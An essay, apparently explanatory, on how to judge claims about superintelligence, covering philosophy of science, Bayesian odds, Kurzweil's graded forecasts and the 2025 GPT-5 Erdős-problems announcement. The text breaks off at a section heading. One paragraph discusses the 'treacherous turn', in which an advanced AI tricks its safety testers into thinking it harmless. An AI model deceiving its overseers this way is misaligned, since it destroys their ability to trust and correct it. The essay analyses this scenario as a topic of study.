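# How to tell credible claims from pseudoscience in public debate about superintelligence

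## The kinds of claim made about superintelligence, and the tests for judging them

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has yet shown one to the public. People debate whether anyone will build such a system, how soon, and what would then happen to humans, in company announcements, parliamentary hearings, bestselling books and research papers. A single speech can contain a checked result, a guess about 2030, an untested argument and a mistake, all delivered in the same tone. Philosophers of science have long worked on a similar problem, called the demarcation problem, of how to separate science from pseudoscience. Pseudoscience consists of doctrines that their promoters present as reliable knowledge, although the doctrines lack the support for it and resist correction. Statisticians use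 Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

In an early account of superintelligence, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the current term common, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that a chess program can beat every person alive and still not count, because the definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains. A system that outdid people at everything except a handful of tasks would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

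Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, and people define it differently. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, describes it in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) as AI "capable of reasoning across a wide range of domains". Others mean a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A chatbot that reasons passably about law, cookery and chemistry might fit Baum's description but fall well short of the stricter one, so whether "AGI has arrived" is true can depend on the speaker's definition.

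Baum's own example of misinformation shows why the separate claims in a sentence need separate tests. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had remarked that, as far as he knew, nobody was running a project to build AGI, partly because "the concept is barely coherent". Baum answered with a survey that had found 45 such projects, including DeepMind, which Google had bought for £400 million, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. The survey settles whether such projects existed. Baum defends the concept's coherence by citing an academic journal and a professional society devoted to AGI. These show that people study the subject, but not that they mean the same thing by it, so Pinker had more of a case on this point than Baum allows.

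### A capability, a date, an argument

Good's paper contains two claims that need quite different handling. One is an argument about a machine that did not exist. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine beats people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human minds far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom quotes this proviso in the book, excerpted on the reading site Bookmate.

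Only the first half of this passage is a proof, though the technology site Gizmodo has described the whole passage as a simple and elegant one. The definition does imply that the machine could design better machines. Whether an explosion would follow depends on facts about the world, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might have to wait for new chips and slow experiments. Judging a conditional argument like this one ("if anyone built such a system, then...") requires checking which steps hold by definition, which rest on facts, and which of those facts somebody could investigate now.

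Good's other claim was a forecast that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which Good considered "more probable than not". Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions about superintelligence, lists the forecast as closed and wrong. A forecast needs a date and a description of the event clear enough that a stranger could later tell whether it happened. Forecasters call these resolution criteria and have to set them in advance.

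Good's two claims, about machine design and about timing, have to be judged separately. No ultraintelligent machine had been built by 2000, which counts against his timing but not against his argument about machine design. Even a flawless argument would not have made the date more likely. People on both sides of the present debate confuse the two claims. Some enthusiasts cite the logic of self-improvement as a reason to expect superintelligence by 2030, and some sceptics cite the missed dates as a reason to think it impossible.

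Claims about the present, such as "this system did X", are the easiest to judge because the evidence already exists, or should. Readers can ask which tasks were used and who chose them, how many attempts and how much help the system got, and whether someone with no stake in the result can repeat the test. Present capabilities also bear on forecasts and arguments about superintelligence, but less directly than publicists suggest, because a system that does X today may or may not be a step toward superintelligence.

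Conditional arguments can conflict in ways that can't be settled immediately. Bostrom worries that an advanced AI could trick its safety testers into thinking it harmless, a scenario known as the treacherous turn. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects unsafe systems to give themselves away before they are clever enough to deceive, which others have named the sordid stumble. Baum notes that only one of these scenarios can happen with any given system, though different systems might behave differently. The dispute is about future machines, but weaker ones can provide evidence. If researchers keep catching clumsy attempts at deception, that gives some support to Goertzel, while a jump directly from no deception to skilled deception would support Bostrom.

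### What philosophers of science would ask

Karl Popper's answer to the demarcation problem is still the most widely used. *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957) traces it to Vienna in 1919, where people were discussing Einstein's theory of gravitation, Marx's theory of history and the psychologies of Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper once described to Adler a child's case that did not seem Adlerian. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. Popper came to see this ease as a weakness. Adler's theory and Freud's could each explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one, so neither case is evidence for either theory. Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted that the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars that appear near it by an amount astronomers could measure during an eclipse.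 If they had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted.

Popper concluded from this that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would rule it out. Confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, whose outcomes we would not have expected without the theory. Supporters can always save a theory after a failure by adding an assumption or reinterpreting its terms, but each rescue lowers the theory's standing.

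Popper would ask what a claim about future AI rules out. "AI will change everything in the coming decades" rules out nothing, and Popper considered such vagueness a soothsayer's trick. He would also look at how people respond when a prediction fails. An enthusiast whose predicted date has passed may say that the machine did arrive, in a subtler form than people expected. A sceptic who said that a task required real intelligence may decide, once a system does it, that it never did. Popper objected that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour, and some critics make a similar objection to the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would cause human extinction.

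Popper's falsifiability criterion treats a prediction that something will happen one day differently from a prediction that it never will. No observation can refute "someone will one day build a superintelligence", because it could always happen later. "No machine will ever match a human novelist" is falsifiable, since a single machine that did so would refute it. Popper used this asymmetry against the rival view that science consists of claims that observation could verify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one objection was that this view makes "unicorns exist" scientific. Under Popper's criterion, then, the sceptic's "never" is scientific and the enthusiast's "one day" is not, but this doesn't show which of them is right. Adding a date makes the enthusiast's claim falsifiable too, although nobody today can check a forecast for 2090.

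Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), thought that Popper had misdescribed how scientists behave. In a 1973 radio talk, transcribed as LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos observed that they do not drop a theory because a fact contradicts it. Newton's theory, for example, could not explain the moon's motion when he published it. On Lakatos's account, scientists defend a research programme, which consists of a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. All programmes face anomalies, so Lakatos judged them by what the adjustments yield. A progressive programme predicts facts that nobody expected, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to predict that a comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did. In a degenerating programme, the adjustments only explain events after they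 happen. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society. When it came in Russia instead, Marxists supplied an explanation.

Lakatos's test judges the record of a whole outlook, or research programme, rather than a single prediction. Examples are the belief that machines will soon overtake us and the opposite belief that present methods are about to hit a wall. Supporters of either may revise their dates without disgrace, but the test is whether, between revisions, they predicted anything surprising that turned out to be true. Young programmes may take decades to produce results, and Lakatos saw nothing dishonest in sticking with a failing one so long as its defenders keep the record public. Theories about machines that nobody has built therefore deserve time, but they should get credit only once their predictions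 succeed.

Lakatos's patience is also a weakness, because he sets no point at which time runs out. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, had looked instead at how practitioners respond to failed predictions. Astronomers could work on a failure with better measurements or a changed theory, while astrologers had no skill that could turn it into an improvement of their craft. Paul Thagard took up the same example in the 1978 article "Why Astrology Is a Pseudoscience" and refused to judge astrology by its newspaper horoscopes. Participants in the superintelligence debate could likewise avoid judging a position by its popular versions. According to the summary *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria*, a theory is pseudoscientific if it has long progressed less than its competitors and faces many unsolved problems, and if its adherents also make no attempt to solve them, do not weigh the theory against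 alternatives, and use evidence selectively. A stalled field is therefore not pseudoscientific if its members work honestly at its problems. Thagard's criteria suggest asking whether a forecaster who got a date wrong published an account of the error, and whether the next forecast took rival views into account.

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, proposed giving up the search for a test that separates science from pseudoscience. His main target was Popper's criterion of testability. Any crank who names an observation that would change his mind meets it, and Laudan's examples include flat-earthers, Big Foot searchers and "the-world-is-about-to-enders". A doctrine that has failed its tests also meets it, since failing them shows that it is testable. Testability describes what a claim means and leaves open whether anyone should believe it. Laudan also argued that no other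 single feature does better. Being well tested, for example, does not set science apart, because much good science is speculative and not yet tested, while carpenters have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush one. He concluded that the word "pseudoscience" has only emotional force, and that the useful question is whether a belief is well founded.

Laudan's advice to drop the word "pseudoscience" is useful for judging claims about AI, because whether forecasting superintelligence "is a science" has no bearing on whether a particular forecast deserves belief. But his case depends on demanding conditions that every science meets and nothing else does. In *The Demarcation Problem*, Massimo Pigliucci argues that we don't need such conditions. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that no single feature is common to all games, from solitaire to football, yet we use the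 word without difficulty. Pigliucci instead places fields on two scales, one for empirical support and one for the soundness of their theory. Particle physics is high on both, and astrology is low on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but no new evidence. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence ranks lower because its theory is sketchy and it has found nothing, but Pigliucci counts it as proto-science rather than pseudoscience.

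Pigliucci's scales rate an argument by how coherent it is and how much evidence it has gained since it was last assessed. In 1965, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion belonged somewhere near the search for extraterrestrials on the resulting chart. Its place can change because people can now measure how well AI systems design other AI systems, while nobody can make an equivalent measurement for aliens.

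### Pseudoscience and its neighbours

The label "pseudoscience" still has a narrow use. Pigliucci and Boudry, in *Why the Demarcation Problem Matters*, roughly define a pseudoscientific theory as one that strays far from the standards of science while its advocates promote it as scientific. Sven Ove Hansson favours a stricter definition in *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under that definition, a pseudoscientific claim conflicts with the most reliable knowledge now available on its subject, and it belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to present that doctrine as the most reliable knowledge there is.

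Hansson compares three biochemists to separate bad science from pseudoscience. The first performs one faulty experiment on a protein, and the second does sloppy work on all sorts of topics. Both are bad scientists. The third runs one sloppy experiment after another and always concludes that the protein has the same role, which no colleague accepts. Only the third is a pseudoscientist, because a doctrine drives the errors. People who make honest mistakes also respond differently to criticism. A palaeontologist who has misidentified a thigh bone will listen to colleagues and probably give in, while a creationist has ready-made ways to avoid the decisive objection.

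A fraudster knows the truth and hides it. A scientist who fakes data to advance a career usually fakes the results colleagues already expect, because surprising results attract inspection. Exaggeration overstates something real, as when a company describes success on ten chosen tasks as mastery of a profession. Much promotional talk is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true as long as it serves their purpose. Speculation is none of these when its author labels it as such. I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" has the label in its title, so a reader can fairly object only to its claim that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

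Hansson's first condition makes it hard to call most statements about superintelligence pseudoscience. A claim can conflict with reliable knowledge only where such knowledge exists, and there is little about whether or when superintelligence will come. More is known about what present systems can do, so a person who keeps denying a result that anyone can recheck is closer to pseudoscience than one who makes a wild guess about when superintelligence will arrive. Hansson treats science denial as a form of pseudoscience, and it typically involves manufacturing a controversy where experts have none.

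The warning signs of pseudoscience still help when the full label does not fit. Hansson's 1983 list includes deference to a person with a supposed special ability to tell what is true, handpicked examples, experiments that others cannot repeat, refusal to run a possible test, and tests that can only come out one way. The philosopher Angelo Fasce gathered 70 criteria from 21 such lists, too many for anyone to use. Maarten Boudry suggests looking only for tricks that create a false impression of reliability, because there are fewer of them than ways of being wrong and they are much the same from field to field. These signs identify a suspicious source, but such a source sometimes makes a true claim, and judging the claim itself requires arithmetic.

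### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

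Suppose a start-up announces that its AI system can do an accountant's entire job without supervision. If about one in a hundred such announcements has held up in the past, the prior probability that this one is true is 1%. An outside accountant then watches the system complete a month's books correctly. The chance of that might be 80% if the claim is true and 4% if it is false, allowing for an easy client or hidden human help. The likelihood ratio is therefore 20, which raises the odds from 1 to 99 up to 20 to 99. That is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%, so the claim is still probably false even though the demonstration is good evidence for it.

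Now suppose that testers with no tie to the company run the system on the books of fifty firms it has never seen, and it gets them right. If this result is again 80% likely when the claim is true, but only 0.08% likely otherwise, the ratio is 1,000. The odds become 1,000 to 99, which is a probability of 1,000/1,099, or about 91%.

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, has an exact meaning here. An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior. Extraordinary evidence is evidence that would hardly ever turn up unless the claim were true. How much evidence is enough depends on where one starts:

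| Prior probability | After evidence 20 times likelier if true | After 100 times | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Vividness is not part of the formula. A company would issue a thrilled press release whether or not it had a working system, so the release has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's estimate. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two independent witnesses with ratios of 20 each have a combined ratio of 400, which raises the probability of the 1% claim to about 80%. Ten newspapers that rewrite the same release count as only one witness because their reports are not independent.

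Most real disagreement is about the prior, the probability assigned to a claim before considering the new evidence. The prior should be based on the record of similar claims, not on how strange the claim feels. That record changes, so an announcement that a machine had proved a famous theorem deserved far more suspicion in 2020 than it does in 2026. The claim that "AI will never do this" also needs a prior, based on how often similar statements have turned out to be right. A prior should never be zero, because no evidence could then raise it. Gizmodo reports that I. J. Good, a committed Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason.

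Popper objected to judging theories by their probability. According to Lakatos, he argued that every theory has a mathematical probability of zero, whatever the evidence. His argument was about universal laws, which cover infinitely many cases. We can readily assign probabilities to claims about particular events, such as "this system did X" or "someone will build Y by 2035."

### Forecasts that no single outcome refutes

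Careful forecasts usually come as probabilities, and a single outcome cannot falsify any probability between 0 and 100%. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but this did not strictly contradict his forecast, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. By Popper's criterion, taken literally, a weather service's forecast of a 70% chance of rain is unfalsifiable too.

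We trust the weather service because we can check whether rain fell on about seven in ten of the days when it forecast a 70% chance. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and results calibration. Scores such as the Brier score measure the gap between forecasts and outcomes. A run of forecasts can also show which of two forecasters is more reliable when a single forecast cannot. For example, one forecaster might give each of ten unrelated breakthroughs a 60% chance of happening by a certain date, while another gives each 10%. If none of them happens, each miss was 40% likely according to the first forecaster and 90% likely according to the second, so it shifts the odds towards the second by a factor of 2.25. Ten misses shift them by a factor of more than 3,000. No single miss refutes the first forecaster, but together the ten are a strong reason to disregard their forecasts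 on this subject.

A forecast about AI can be credible before its date arrives, and even if the event doesn't occur. It needs a stated probability, terms that a stranger could judge, and a forecaster with enough settled forecasts to show how often the events they call 60% likely happen. The last requirement is hard to meet for superintelligence, which will arrive once or not at all. The forecaster's record has to come from other questions, most of them closer in time and easier to define, and skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to events decades away. The best evidence would be many dated predictions about technology, published over a long career and worded clearly enough for other people to score.

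## Ray Kurzweil's singularity forecasts, graded by himself and by others

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has published dated predictions about technology since the 1980s, a longer record than most people who forecast superintelligence have. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. By 2019, a $1,000 computer would match the computing power of a human brain, and people would begin to have automated personalities as companions and lovers. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which is AGI in its stricter sense. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging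 with machines.

He calls this last event the singularity. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defined it as technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, explained that he had in mind a black hole's event horizon, a boundary that outsiders can hardly see past, rather than the mathematical sense of a point where a quantity goes to infinity.

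### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil bases his law on the claim that an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Progress therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. He adds that success attracts money and people, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single method, such as packing more transistors onto a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and then a new method takes over. Kurzweil treats biological evolution and technology as one continuous process of this kind.

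Kurzweil's best evidence is about computers. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Other people can check these figures by collecting them again.

The general claim is much harder to check. Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The total is nearer 15,000 years if the rate doubles smoothly, and about 20,000 if each decade is counted at its final rate. Neither figure means much without a unit of progress, because a historian could not determine whether 2015 contained nearly three times as much progress as 2000.

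### Why the countdown is a straight line

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) supported the general claim with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, such as the origin of life, agriculture or the personal computer. The point's horizontal position is the number of years since the milestone, and its height is the number of years from that milestone to the next. The origin of life is at the top left, two billion years before the first cells. The personal computer is at the bottom right, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a tenfold change, and the points lie close to a straight line.

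The line owes a great deal to the axes. If a milestone happened *t* years ago, the next one on the list came later but before now, so the gap *g* between them must be shorter than *t*. Suppose the gap is always the same fraction *c* of the milestone's age. Then

$$\log g = \log t + \log c$$

which is a straight line with a slope of 1. The fraction doesn't even need to be constant. If it wanders between 10% and 90%, the points move up and down by less than one tenfold step, on a chart whose milestones span about eight.

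Here is an invented history of a village:

| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Village founded | 4,000 | 3,100 |
| Church | 900 | 300 |
| Bridge | 600 | 350 |
| Market hall | 250 | 110 |
| School | 140 | 50 |
| Railway station | 90 | 60 |
| Supermarket | 30 | 18 |
| Broadband | 12 | 9 |
| New bus shelter | 3 | – |

On two logarithmic axes, the best straight line through the eight complete rows has a slope of 0.97, and the correlation is 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. That is no reason to think the village is heading for a singularity. The list gets denser towards the present because a local historian remembers the building works of the last decade and knows almost nothing about those of the Bronze Age. The axes alone don't create the appearance of acceleration, since a list with one milestone every century would give a flat line. But almost any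 list that gets denser towards the present gives a near-straight sloping line, whether history sped up or the list's author knew more about recent events.

The biologist PZ Myers, quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), objected to Kurzweil's choice of milestones, which run through mammals and primates to humans. He pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar branching points and asked whether cows had also been on course for the singularity.

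Kurzweil answers this kind of objection in his book by plotting fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which show the same trend in a thicker band. But the lists were not independent, according to the physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the data. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, explained that one list was an average of thirteen others. Another had reached him without dates, so he supplied them, and a third consisted of his own guesses. The other lists had heavily influenced both. Only Sagan's list covered the entire period with its own dates. The fifteen lists are therefore much weaker evidence than fifteen independent ones would be, and even independent lists would share a bias, because people living in the present wrote them all.

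The chart also stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the line to 2005 and got a major invention roughly every week. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, added that anyone drawing the same chart in 1800 would have found a singularity due in 1800. Kurzweil replied to both that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. He is right about the mathematics, but if nobody can extend the chart, it cannot support any date, so his forecasts for 2029 and 2045 have to rest on the trend in computing.

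*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis of the chart, fits an equation to it that goes to infinity in 2029, the year of Kurzweil's forecast. The match is not very remarkable, because the milestones cover billions of years and end close to 2000, and a curve of this type will tend to go to infinity soon after the list ends, regardless of what happens later.

Modis had an objection to the computing trend as well. Growth in nature, he argued, follows an S-curve, or logistic function:

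$$N(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth and *t*₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so early data cannot show where the ceiling is. Modis tried to estimate the ceiling using world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip. He judged when growth in each had begun to look explosive, and found that this happened at between 3% and 28% of the eventual ceiling. He concluded that if computing reaches that stage in 2045, it can grow less than a hundredfold further, while Kurzweil's forecasts need many trillions of times more.

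The estimate is shaky because Modis himself had shown that when an exponential starts to look explosive depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that a new curve begins where the old one ends, as when transistors succeeded vacuum tubes. This describes the last century of computing well but doesn't guarantee that another technology will replace the current one.

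### One list, three scores

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he considered 102 of 108 predictions (94%) correct or essentially correct in an earlier count.

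Kurzweil complained, with some justice, that critics picked out his failures and ignored the rest. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised a grading that avoided this. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the 2009 list into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers on the forums LessWrong and Reddit to rate them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, and together they made 531 assessments. The rules allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and did not penalise trivial predictions. But vague statements got no benefit of the doubt, and volunteers had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have taken each one to mean. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering site, graded the list under nearly the same rules.

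In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements, 34 volunteers and 3,078 assessments.

| List and grader | Correct, or true and weakly true | Partly correct or undecidable | Wrong, or false and weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong's volunteers | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

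Armstrong measured agreement among the 2019 volunteers by the standard deviation of their marks on the five-point scale, which would be 0 if everyone gave the same mark and 2 if half said "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97, which is moderate agreement. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including one that phone calls would routinely carry three-dimensional images. They disagreed most about the prediction that lack of a computer would rarely be a problem for students. Some wording was unclear, and one person who replied to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers, could not tell what a statement about employees' learning meant.

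Delays account for little of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42%. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" mainly for predictions that he expected to come true within a couple of years, and leaving those out lowers his score only to 78%. The volunteers had also already allowed for a two-year delay. The gap depends much more on how generously the grader reads each word. Kurzweil marked as correct a prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, such as rings and earrings. His evidence included iPods worn on blouses and a jacket with pockets for gadgets. To get close to the dozen computers per person he had predicted, he counted the printer on the desk. He had a better case for marking correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because the full passage was plainly about devices that make calls and give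 directions.

The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, with local roads still conventional. One volunteer graded the two halves separately, marking the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would stay the same.

Kurzweil may know of products that the volunteers had never heard of, so some of their "false" marks could be mistakes. But he has the most to gain from a high score, and people who volunteer on a futurology forum are unlikely to be hostile to him, so the volunteers' percentages are the better estimate of his accuracy. They are also a decent result for ten-year predictions, many of them quite specific, and Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. Armstrong had no rival list from 1999 to grade, so we don't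 know how Kurzweil compares with other forecasters. Kurzweil did not attach probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the list as one of its five case studies.

### Self-grading under published rules

Forecasters can grade themselves more credibly than Kurzweil did. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each naming an event, a threshold and a deadline. The next year's edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a reason. Its writers never edit the original wording. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is 48% on hits alone or 57% with half credit for partials. They publish both figures and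 advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

They differ most from Kurzweil in how they treat late predictions. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later nobody had, so they recorded a miss, and they left it as a miss when spending caught up. Short deadlines make it easier to be this strict, and the score still depends on which predictions they choose. Their forecasts about companies and products did much better (75% with half credit) than those about investment or geopolitics (38% each). The AI 2027 team, which wrote a scenario of rapid AI progress, also grades its own forecasts.

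### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

In 2002 Kurzweil made a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, with $20,000 at stake, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The two men negotiated detailed rules, so this version of the 2029 forecast has strict terms. Kurzweil has since argued that if a machine passed in 2033, he would lose the money but his vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expected it to take centuries, if it happened at all. A four-year error would be much smaller than theirs, but it would still be an error, and Kurzweil was excusing it nineteen years before the deadline.

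The date is three years away and no longer looks eccentric. AI systems converse fluently, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Taken literally, "everything that any human being can do" also includes nursing a patient and rewiring an old house, and no machine yet does all of that.

Kurzweil's predicted route to human-level AI has held up less well than his predicted date. In 2006 he argued that the software would be available because scientists would work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. He thought this feasible partly because the human genome, once compressed, holds at most 100 million bytes. Myers objected that the genome is not a design for the brain, which takes shape as cells interact during development. Neuroscientists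 have not worked out those principles in the twenty years since. Today's leading systems learned mainly from vast quantities of text and code. Kurzweil allowed for other routes, and he was right that cheaper computing would matter, since nobody in 1999 could have afforded the calculations that train these systems.

If a machine meets his terms by 2029, that will be evidence for his argument from computing power, which led him to expect human-level AI at about that time, but not for the countdown chart, which he says gives no date.

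## A false and a true claim of mathematical breakthrough

Kurzweil and the volunteers who graded him disagreed mostly about what his words meant. Mathematical claims should leave less room for such disagreement, because a problem either has a solution or doesn't. In October 2025 an executive at OpenAI wrongly announced ten mathematical breakthroughs, and thirteen months later a mathematician at Anthropic correctly announced a much bigger one. But neither announcement came with a proof that a person could read.

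### Ten problems "listed as open"

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, scattered across many papers and books. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across problem 339 and thought it looked too easy to have stayed open so long. He put it into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper containing the answer, as Howlett (2026) recounts in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*. He then teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to try the site's other open problems.

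Sawhney and Sellke describe their procedure in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. It found published solutions to ten of the problems. Problem 1043, for example, asks how wide certain shapes in the plane can be. Erdős and two co-authors posed it in 1958, and a 1961 paper settled it.

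eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) puts the public retellings in order. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, posted that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The quotation marks were his, and nobody could have misunderstood him. Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that they had all "been open for decades".

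Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with the solution. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The post then disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

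| Wording | What had happened | What readers took it to mean | Question that separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellke: "listed as open" | Bloom knew of no published solution | Nobody had a solution | Who keeps the list, and what does "open" mean on it? |
| Weil: "found solutions" | GPT-5 located old papers | GPT-5 worked out new proofs | Who wrote each solution, and when? |
| Weil: "previously unsolved" | Other people had solved all ten | GPT-5 solved them first | What did the researchers ask GPT-5 to do? |

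Asking who wrote each solution would have been enough to stop the announcement. A mathematician had solved problem 1043 in 1961, and Weil could have learned this from Sellke, who worked for the same company. Bubeck had less excuse because, as the news site The Decoder points out, he knew what GPT-5 had done and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". He later deleted his post and said that people had misunderstood him, but the AI critic Marcus did not believe this explanation. Whatever anyone intended, people shortened the message each time they passed it on and left out the part that made it true.

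Some critics then overcorrected. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier". But the searches were hard. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have held the answer. The solution to another problem was in a paper that proved a more general result, so GPT-5 had to connect two differently worded statements. Sawhney and Sellke, who have both worked for OpenAI, judge that this takes a "genuine understanding of mathematics". Whether or not they are right, anybody can look up the references and confirm that they answer the questions.

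### An 18-page proof and nine readers

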